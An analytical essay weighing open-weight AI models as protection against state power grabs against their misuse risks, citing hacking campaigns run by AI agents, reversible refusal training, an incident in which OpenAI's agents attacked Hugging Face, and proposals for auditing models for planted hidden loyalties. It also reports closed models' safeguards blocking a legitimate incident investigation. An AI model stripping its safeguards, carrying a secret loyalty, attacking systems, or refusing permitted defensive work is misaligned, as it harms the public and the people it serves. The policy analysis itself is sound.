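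The president might get such help from a government system anyway. The colonel probably couldn't, so an open model would improve the colonel's chances more. Wide access takes away the ruler's advantage partly by giving the same tools to mid-ranking rivals, some of whom may want to replace the ruler without restoring anyone's freedom.

The developer of a closed model can block a plotter's requests and report them, but someone who runs an open model in private can avoid both. That privacy would protect officers planning a coup just as well as it protects a dissident from the secret police.

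## Does wide access help attackers more than it protects citizens?

Hackers and the people defending against them already use open-weight models. Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers mostly use these models to carry out familiar kinds of attacks faster and against more targets. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, where the possible harm is far greater. People who fear their government have an extra reason to worry about misuse, because a frightened public may give officials powers that would make a power grab easier.

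### What a developer gives up

A company that catches a criminal using its closed model can ban the account, search its logs for similar cases and tighten its filters. A developer who has published a model's weights has none of these options for copies running on other people's machines, and can't recall them. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, but they also credit open weights with benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources.

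Some of a closed model's safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests, run outside the model on the company's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get them. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. According to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. When the institute tested recent open-weight models on hacking, safeguards barely interfered.

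The contrast with closed models isn't absolute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company hosting an open-weight model knows which model its customers are using, so it could work with the developer to monitor them. The paper also notes that customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, if the company allows that.

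### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions online.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. If the worry is that extortion gangs will use a new open-weight model against hospitals, an analyst would first describe the threat precisely, estimate how often gangs succeed without such a model, and examine how well hospitals' current defences work. The analyst would then look for evidence of what the model adds to the threat, assess how hard it would be for hospitals to defend against the added threat, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

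In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, and found that most of it did not clearly measure marginal risk. Researchers often reached different conclusions because they looked at different steps in assessing risk. The evidence has since improved, at least for hacking, but in November 2026 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

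The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. Kimi K3 adds a lot to the hacking tools of 2020 but less to GLM-5.2, which people could already download. If analysts always compare a new model with the previous open release, they may approve a long series of small increases in harm. Ten releases that each made attacks 10 percent more harmful would together make them about 2.6 times as harmful (1.1^10). Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. A release that looks safe can also become more dangerous later if someone fine-tunes it, so the risk management framework recommends repeating the comparison when circumstances change.

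### Hacking with open models

AISI cares about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones partly because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Organizations with access to the best closed models have a few months to find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards. By then, attacks may also be much cheaper. AISI paid $0.28 per task to run DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, counting only tasks that both models always solved.

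Kimi K3 went further than earlier open-weight models in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

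The institutes had tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal therefore has to choose between a stronger model that may refuse to help and a weaker one that probably won't. The weaker model may be enough to attack groups that wide access is supposed to protect from the state, such as charities, union branches and local newspapers, since they rarely have security staff.

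In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that Chinese-linked spies had used DeepSeek and a second commercial model with ARTEX, a program that lets language models operate hacking tools (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and chip companies. The AI agents chose and ran most of the commands, and a person stepped in at important decisions.

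CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers spied or did further damage after breaking into nine organizations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in many of those cases. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. The techniques were familiar. CrowdStrike concluded that such tools would allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

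It is harder to tell how much open weights contributed to this harm. The spies had been attacking governments and think tanks since 2021, apparently without AI tools of this kind. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. And if the group reached DeepSeek's model through the company's own online service, DeepSeek could have cut it off, and the campaign would be better evidence against weak safeguards than against published weights.

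The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 gives a clearer reason to think open models make a difference. The firm says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that hackers linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI. These hackers also want Western models, but the stricter safeguards take much more effort to get around. Some hackers do it anyway, and one company that sells hacking software used ChatGPT to help build a tool for decrypting a think tank employee's Signal messages. TeamT5 had not yet seen anyone use Kimi K3 in an attack, probably because it costs too much to run, so the price of hardware seems to limit some hackers as well as ordinary citizens.

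Lower prices matter more to small criminals than to states. The agents in one ARTEX intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI calculated for its simulated attacks, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 200 targets would cost about $3,300 and $238,000. An intelligence agency could pay either bill, but a lone criminal probably couldn't pay the larger one. People outside governments have begun to use ARTEX too. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs use it, and CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was likely behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX's developer withdrew it in October because of the misuse, but other people keep sharing copies.

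This evidence is awkward for advocates of wide access. Many of the best-documented attackers using open models work for a state or are linked to one, and a government can use the same cheap tools against exiles, journalists and opposition parties. A government could also do this with its own closed models, so keeping model weights private would not remove the danger. But poorer governments cannot build such models, so they gain from free ones.

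### Defending with open models

The best-known case in favour of open models is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried closed models, which required submitting real attack commands for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said that the company had tried Anthropic's Fable 5, according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

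Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped staff reconstruct the attack, identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days and did not have to send any of the stolen credentials to another company.

It is less clear how much GLM-5.2 helped to stop the attack. Jernite said the company had contained it "very quickly using this model". OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open-source models when OpenAI's staff got in touch. But Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 in its own disclosure only in connection with the analysis. It lists the repairs separately, including closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The case is therefore good evidence that an open model can speed up an investigation,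 but weaker evidence that it can repel an attack.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the episode proved that the safeguards on American models had harmed defence. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organizations to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an attack.

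Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by checking who their customers are and relaxing the filters for genuine defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners. A large company like Hugging Face would probably pass this check, but an opposition party investigating whether the security services had read its email might not, particularly if the government helped decide who qualified.

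The attacker in this case was a closed model, so keeping weights private did not protect Hugging Face. But a single successful defence doesn't show that defenders will generally have the advantage. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nothing guarantees a stable balance in which law-abiding people with AI cancel out criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Even if such a balance is possible, he thinks the world might first go through a period of destructive attacks. Developers can make that period less dangerous by warning defenders before publishing a model. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai, for example, told organizations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

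### Biology

A disease is harder to defend against, because a software update can't fix it. In a debate described in Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026), Metta Spencer imagined someone using an open model to engineer a deadly strain of Ebola and releasing it in Toronto. She said an AI model in the local library would do nothing to stop the virus from spreading. Her opponent, Brian von Herzen, replied that governments could put safeguards on synthetic biology instead of on models, much as safeguards have kept people from building nuclear bombs even though the physics is widely known. Wroe notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made an exception for biological threats when he argued that a balance of power would keep people safe.

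The main experimental evidence so far is somewhat reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. Both could use ordinary websites, but only one could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without being taught the procedures on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy.

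Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Biologists and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were often wrong about which pieces of DNA to use.

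The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

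The trial's main limitation is that it tested models from mid-2025. Closed models have improved a lot since then, and open-weight models trail them by less than a year on most general tests, so people can probably now download models about as capable as those in the trial, or better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory without attracting attention.

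Experienced scientists may be more dangerous users than beginners. The FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Someone with that training would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking it useful questions, and a trial of novices can't measure how much a model would help such a person. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. If those models were released openly, any safeguards that depend on the company's servers would no longer work.

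### When misuse brings emergency powers

Misuse of AI can also make a state power grab more likely, which is the danger that wide access is meant to reduce. After a serious attack, people want protection quickly, and a government can ask for powers that voters or judges would normally refuse. The day after an arsonist set fire to the German parliament building in February 1933, Adolf Hitler's government obtained a decree that suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls.

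Democracies usually survive such moments, but their governments can keep emergency powers after the emergency ends and use them against people who had nothing to do with it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that let officials search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, officials had used these powers against climate activists. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament then made modified versions of several powers permanent. Governments can also show restraint. After a far-right terrorist killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the prime minister promised more democracy and more openness.

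Governments have already moved to restrict AI models without a disaster. In June 2026, a US order withdrew Fable 5 from the public after reports of a way around its safeguards, and China has proposed banning exports of models for attacking critical infrastructure. Neither government declared an emergency or seized power. But an attack on hospitals or the electricity supply would give officials a much stronger argument for searching people's computers, registering owners of powerful hardware or reading chatbot conversations.

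The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this line of thought to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city. Bostrom thought that in such a world, governments might have to watch everybody all the time. He described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He recognized that rulers could abuse such a system and did not recommend building it now.

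Bostrom's argument is alarming for advocates of wide access because it gives a government a sincere reason to build the surveillance they fear most. If an open model ever let any skilled student make a pandemic virus, even many civil libertarians might accept that surveillance. Evidence from hacking and the novice trial doesn't show that any published model is close to being a black ball. But developers can't withdraw an open model once they publish it, and they may not know it is a black ball until somebody uses it to cause harm.

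*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, applies the idea of a "narrow corridor" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The idea comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty lasts only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to control the state. The paper warns that AGI could push a country towards despotism by improving surveillance and automating officials' decisions. AGI could also leave the state too weak to govern, as private groups with powerful AI stopped needing or obeying it.

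Wide access to AI is meant to keep a country from becoming despotic, but too much could weaken the state's ability to protect people. That weakness can itself lead to despotism. If gangs shut down a hospital every month and the police can't stop them, voters may choose a leader who promises order by any means. Bullock and colleagues therefore favour technical safeguards, human oversight of automated government and rules that adapt as the technology changes.

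Advocates fairly reply that governments can find an excuse without open models. Closed models can also cause frightening incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and a ruler can exaggerate a threat or stage an attack. So only the additional fear caused by open models should count against them, just as only their marginal risk should. But that additional fear could be considerable if police traced a deadly attack to a model that anyone could download, and no company could stop the next one.

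### The case for waiting

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people worried about AI should not spend their political influence on banning open weights in advance. He is neutral about open weights. He thinks they probably can't last, but values them because they let users own their AI instead of borrowing it on a company's terms.

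Alexander's argument is mainly about politics. He writes that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster that has not happened, then demand drastic action after a small disaster. Fighting for early action therefore makes sense only if waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of hacking. Criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but the government would act long before the internet became unusable.

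Biological attacks worry him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first deadly AI-assisted attack might kill two people, and he thinks the government would then panic and "ban everything". He admits that accepting such deaths sounds callous.

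Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI could go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts one. In that case, the first warning could be a catastrophe. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get the public's attention.

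The strength of the counterargument depends on how fast AI improves and how often people attempt attacks. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took four months, to pick an illustrative figure, the whole change would take three years. If attempts happen at random, the chance that none occurs in that time is about 5 percent when they average one a year and about 55 percent when they average one every five years. Alexander's reply about hacking doesn't remove this danger, because a wave of hacking might lead a government to restrict hacking tools but not biological knowledge.

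Alexander's plan is also less attractive to people who want open models as protection against the state. He is deciding when to support a ban, and he can accept one imposed in a panic. People who fear a power grab have more reason to dread that, since a panicking government may restrict much more than AI models. Alexander says he would be shocked if open models avoided even a small disaster of the kind that leads to a ban. If he is right, governments may stop new releases before citizens need them to resist a would-be dictator.

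### A break-even calculation

Under the rule for hedges, wide access is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. The numbers below are invented. They cover one country over ten years, with all harms, including deaths and lost freedom, expressed in money.

| | Critic | Undecided person | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a power grab (*p*) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of harm prevented (*r*) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
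| Harm from a power grab (*L*) | $20 trillion | $20 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *r* × *L*) | $2 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Added misuse harm (*C*) | $100 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Result | Loses $98 billion | Gains $5 billion | Gains $90 billion |

All three agree that a power grab would be terrible, so they do not dispute *L*. Critics usually dispute *r*, because they expect the state to keep its advantage in computing power, police and soldiers whatever AI citizens have on their laptops. Some also think *p* is low. Wroe, for instance, says that the alternative to unrestricted access is sensible regulation by accountable, elected governments, which assumes that those governments will stay accountable. Advocates dispute *C*. They point out that attackers have other tools, and that the benefits to defenders, such as the days of work Hugging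 Face avoided, should be subtracted from the damage.

Biological risk makes *C* especially hard to estimate. If open models added a one-in-a-thousand chance over the decade of a pandemic causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected cost would be $20 billion, enough by itself to cancel the undecided person's benefit. If the added chance were one in a hundred thousand, the expected cost would be $200 million and would hardly matter. An experiment with 153 people cannot distinguish between those two probabilities.

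The calculation changes again if misuse makes a power grab more likely. Let *d* be the increase in its probability. Without wide access, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With wide access, a grab is more likely but does less harm, and society also bears the cost of misuse, so the expected loss is (*p* + *d*) × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*. Wide access is then worthwhile only if

*p* × *r* × *L* − *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*

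If misuse raises the undecided person's estimate of the chance of a power grab from 2 percent to 2.1 percent, the second term is 0.001 × 0.95 × $20 trillion, or $19 billion. That leaves $1 billion of the $20 billion benefit, which is less than the $15 billion cost of misuse. The break-even point for this person is an estimate of about 2.03 percent.

The result is this sensitive because wide access prevents only a small share of the harm from each power grab, so every additional grab does nearly all of its harm. The advocate's numbers leave more room for error, since wide access remains worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a grab from 5 percent to more than 5.5 percent. A crackdown could also weaken the protection by stopping new open releases. If that reduced the undecided person's *r* from 5 percent to 3 percent, the expected benefit would fall to $12 billion, and wide access would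 no longer be worth its cost even if the chance of a power grab stayed at 2 percent.

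## Can power over AI be divided without publishing the weights?

A person can oppose both published weights and a government monopoly on powerful AI, and several people who fear concentrated power have proposed other ways to divide it. Critics of open weights say advocates offer a false choice between giving everyone powerful AI and letting the government monopolize it. David Wroe, writing in Open Forum, says nobody is proposing limitless access for governments and none for everyone else. That is nearly true, though Davidson and colleagues cite two 2024 calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, one of them from a commission that advises the US Congress.

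Advocates reply that regulation protects people only while regulators are independent, and that a leader who wants more power takes control of them early, as Erdoğan did with Turkey's judges. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg writes that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked out well. He would rather have individuals, businesses, governments and competing AI systems check one another (Sunnetci, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*).

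The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, illustrates the advocates' worry. It would require frontier developers to produce safety plans and incident reports. After a first look at the bill, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would enforce it, and that states would permanently lose the power to act. If that official chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could. The bill would also create an emergency power to shut models down, which an official with bad motives might be more willing to use.

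A captured regulator can do less damage if its inaction doesn't stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute sees this as a weakness, because the rule would mean little unless CAISI had enough staff and tools. But it also protects against abuse by the state, since officials could not keep a model from the public by delaying the test.

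### Sharing the best models among institutions

Davidson and colleagues would give several independent bodies access to the strongest models, choosing them according to what each model can do. AI that finds security flaws would go first to people who protect critical systems, and more widely once they had fixed the worst flaws. Several people would monitor the work so that nobody could secretly keep a flaw for later. AI that does AI research would go to employees on many teams and to outside auditors, so that no executive could give a model a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find. If AI for planning and persuasion was too dangerous to publish, it would still go to auditors, every political party and foreign governments.

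Giving political parties access would do the most to prevent gradual entrenchment, and it would help few criminals. If a president used a superhuman AI adviser to look for loopholes in the rules on appointing judges, the opposition could ask the same model the same question that day, without waiting for an open-weight version.

*The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, points out that when Lutnick partially reopened Mythos 5 in June 2026, more than 100 American institutions got the model back while the public had neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile executive with the same power to choose who gets access could give a model to its allies and leave out the opposition. If a statute guaranteed access to the legislature, the courts and each large party, the executive would have to break the law openly to cut them off. It might do so anyway, and they would lose access at once because the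 model runs on a company's servers.

Giving only chosen organizations access may also break competition law. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical infrastructure, get a model their competitors can't have. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument that this could violate the US ban on agreements that restrain trade.

Sharing would matter even more if a government merged all frontier development into one project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid this unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. If it happened, they would want several companies to sell access to the project's models, and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues against centralizing because the United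 States can beat China at building the best AI but can't beat an authoritarian system at concentrating power.

### Buying from several suppliers

If one company supplied all of an army's AI, a loyalty hidden in its models would affect every drone and robot. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armies to buy from several companies. Those companies must also build on models from different developers, or one developer's hidden loyalty could still reach all their products.

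Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's models have an independent 5 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If an army buys from one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that all its machines are disloyal. If it buys from three, that chance falls to one in 8,000 (0.05³), but the chance that at least some are disloyal rises to about 14 percent. Since plotters may need only part of an army, buying from three suppliers is safer only if somebody can stop the disloyal machines. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

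Having several suppliers does not protect a country from a president who lawfully commands all the AI weapons. To guard against that, Davidson and colleagues propose dividing command. Each officer could control a small group of weapons, or large operations could require approval from several senior people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. A president could replace those people with loyalists, but that would take time and others would notice.

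The executive also buys the AI, so it can drop the policy. And competition helps it replace a company that refuses its demands, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic. According to thezvi, Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for a union at Google DeepMind, says the company signed a Pentagon contract worded so loosely that the Pentagon can do what it wants. About 600 employees had signed a letter against giving in.

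### Models that refuse, and auditors who check them

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They already write a document, called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave, and they train the model to follow it. Davidson and colleagues would add rules that the model must obey the law and must not help anyone get around a laboratory's security or plant hidden loyalties in other models. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down a revolt, so a ruler would still depend on people who might refuse.

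Such rules are hard to write. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and it might be unclear which of them a model should obey. Many steps in a slow power grab, such as lobbying, are legal, and each request looks harmless on its own. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to log how people use their models and look for patterns over many sessions. If companies logged the general public's use this way, they would create the kind of records that make closed models risky for dissidents.

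Executives could avoid the rules by using a version of the model without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues propose that laboratories either not make such a version or require several people's permission to use it. Auditors would check whether anyone had planted a hidden loyalty in the normal version. They would need the training data, the code and the record of changes to the code, because hiding a sophisticated loyalty may take unusual code. A laboratory could also give each stage of training to a different team, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places to expose any later tampering.

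Auditors may get some of this access for other reasons. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He was worried about AI speeding up its own development and about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluators could also look for hidden loyalties.

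A hostile executive could demand a version without the rules, retrain an open-weight model to obey, or classify the work and shut out the auditors. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but reply that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon dispute only partly supports them, since Anthropic kept its terms but lost the work. Their better argument is that many leaders are opportunists. A leader with no plan for a coup might ask an unrestricted AI how to achieve some goal and learn that the best way is a coup. If nobody has such an AI, the leader may never seriously consider seizing power.

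### Publicly funded AI

Published weights are of little use to people who can't afford to run them. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) compare open models to a library with so many free books that visitors can't find one without hiring a guide. They want public money to pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. Governments, universities and nonprofits would manage the systems.

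In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes a "public option" comparable to public roads or the postal service. The government would fund models and offer them alongside private ones, and an accountable agency would run them. The public would have a say in how to allocate scarce computing power and how to license AI for sensitive uses such as policing.

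Both proposals are mainly a response to corporate power and are riskier for someone who fears the state. A government that runs the public model can read people's questions, change the answers and close accounts. Tan and colleagues even count China's close control over its AI companies as one of four existing forms of public AI. The others are contracts with private laboratories (for example, in India), cooperation between universities and civic groups (in New York State), and direct public services (Sweden's GPT-SW3 model).

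Tan and colleagues accept that public AI could be inefficient or be controlled by special interests. They reply that well-run public institutions have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows public AI can be designed to resist such control. GPS is not a reassuring example, because the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. CERN is a better example, because more than 20 countries run it together, so no single government can take it over. Tan and colleagues favour similar arrangements for AI, such as an "Airbus for AI" made up of public utilities in several countries.

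Governments could also pay for computers in universities and libraries that run open models, without being able to see the queries. That would narrow the gap in computing power between households and data centres, but somebody would still have to publish the weights.

### Publishing models after a delay

Under delayed release, a company sells a new model as a closed service at first and publishes the weights later. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and lets testers see how people misuse the closed version. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended auditing the strongest closed models partly because those models show what open ones may be able to do later.

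In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer made a Manhattan Institute proposal to offer companies antitrust protection in return for releasing open models on a schedule. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release, without giving away the companies' most valuable work. Gupta and his co-authors think a narrow range of models would meet all these conditions.

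Companies' willingness to publish anything in exchange for an antitrust exemption depends on how much they want the exemption. According to Just Security, company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security. But antitrust officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". If officials convince companies that cooperating on security is already legal, the companies will have less reason to publish anything for an exemption.

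*Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring each frontier laboratory to publish a much smaller "analog" of its best model, trained on the same data with the same objectives and released after a set delay. The analogs are meant to help safety researchers, but people with only a gaming graphics card could also run them. One way to enforce this would be through the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the Commerce Department's export controls. The department, which withdrew Fable 5, might then be responsible for making companies publish the analogs.

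Some advocates reject any deliberate delay in open release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could lead to "digital feudalism". It also notes that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in part because it was weaker than the company's closed models.

A hostile executive could stop the process at any time before publication. It could fail every model if it controlled the testers, or otherwise issue an export control the day before the weights were due to be released. Once a company publishes the weights, the protection no longer depends on the government's goodwill. No binding version of the independent tests exists yet. The US government has a voluntary review before release, but MacCarthy (2026) reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models.

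### How the alternatives compare

| Measure | Form of power grab it addresses | Added misuse risk | Dependence on the state's good faith | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Exclusive control, gradual entrenchment | Highest, because nobody can recall a dangerous model | Low for existing copies, high for new releases | Yes, mostly from Chinese companies |
| Strongest models shared among institutions | Exclusive control, gradual entrenchment | Low | High if officials choose the institutions, lower if a statute does | Partly, as with Mythos 5 |
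| Several suppliers of military AI | Coups that use secretly loyal AI | Almost none | High, because the executive does the buying | Partly, since the Pentagon deals with several AI companies |
| Models that refuse to help with coups | Coups, and illegal steps in gradual entrenchment | None, and may reduce misuse | Moderate, because officials can switch suppliers | Partly, through general training to refuse harmful requests |
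| Audits for secret loyalties | Coups that use secretly loyal AI | Almost none | Moderate, because officials can shut auditors out | Only in early research |
| Public AI | Mainly corporate monopoly | Depends on its safeguards | Very high if one government runs it, lower if several do | Yes, on a small scale |
| Delayed open release | Gradual entrenchment | Lower than immediate release | High before publication, low afterwards | Only when companies choose it |

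Only full open release and delayed release leave citizens with AI that a government can't switch off. But they do little about secretly loyal military AI. Audits and multiple suppliers address that problem directly and add almost no misuse risk, so there is a good case for adopting both whatever a society decides about open weights.

### How long should the delay be?

A society could give the newest models to several institutions, with safeguards, and publish the weights after a delay. Whether this would satisfy both sides depends largely on the length of the delay.

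Take the invented president who gets sole use of a new model in January 2030 and needs two years to replace enough judges. If insiders have the model for three months before its closed release, and people need one month to set up the open version, a delay of *R* months gives the opposition the model in time only if

3 + *R* + 1 < 24

so the delay must be shorter than 20 months. With a delay of one year, the opposition would have the model in May 2031, eight months before the president finished. With two years, it would be four months too late. If task length kept doubling every four months, the president's newest model in May 2031 could handle tasks about 16 times as long (2^(16/4)). The opposition could still use its older model to check a decree or prepare a lawsuit, and if political parties already had access to the newest models, it would not have to wait at all.

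Critics worried about hacking want defenders to have enough time to fix their systems. A one-year delay would bind only the countries that adopted it, though it looks like a large improvement on the current gap of about four to seven months between closed and open-weight models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics thought Kimi K3 was about as good as the best public models from early 2026 when it came out in July. If Chinese companies keep releasing such models after six months, a one-year American delay will mostly lead people to download Chinese models instead. It could still help defenders with hacking, where K3 was much further behind.

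The Manhattan Institute's commercial aim requires a shorter delay. An American model published a year late would probably be worse than the latest Chinese one, so few businesses would choose it. It would still be useful as a backup for a country that had lost its supply of Chinese models.

A delay of about a year therefore seems a reasonable compromise for general abilities, though even six months would be too long for the published weights to help stop a coup that took less than five. A year's delay helps against biological weapons only if vaccines, or checks on who can order dangerous DNA, improve in that time. Developers could publish a general model on schedule and withhold one with dangerous biological skills for as long as it failed the tests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for stronger models and suggests that some weights might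 eventually go only to verified users.

Verification has a drawback for dissidents, who would have to identify themselves to somebody. The Bulletin article accepts this kind of trade-off, arguing that very powerful AI can't be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once. A university or press association could check applicants so that the government wouldn't hold the list of names, though police could still demand it.

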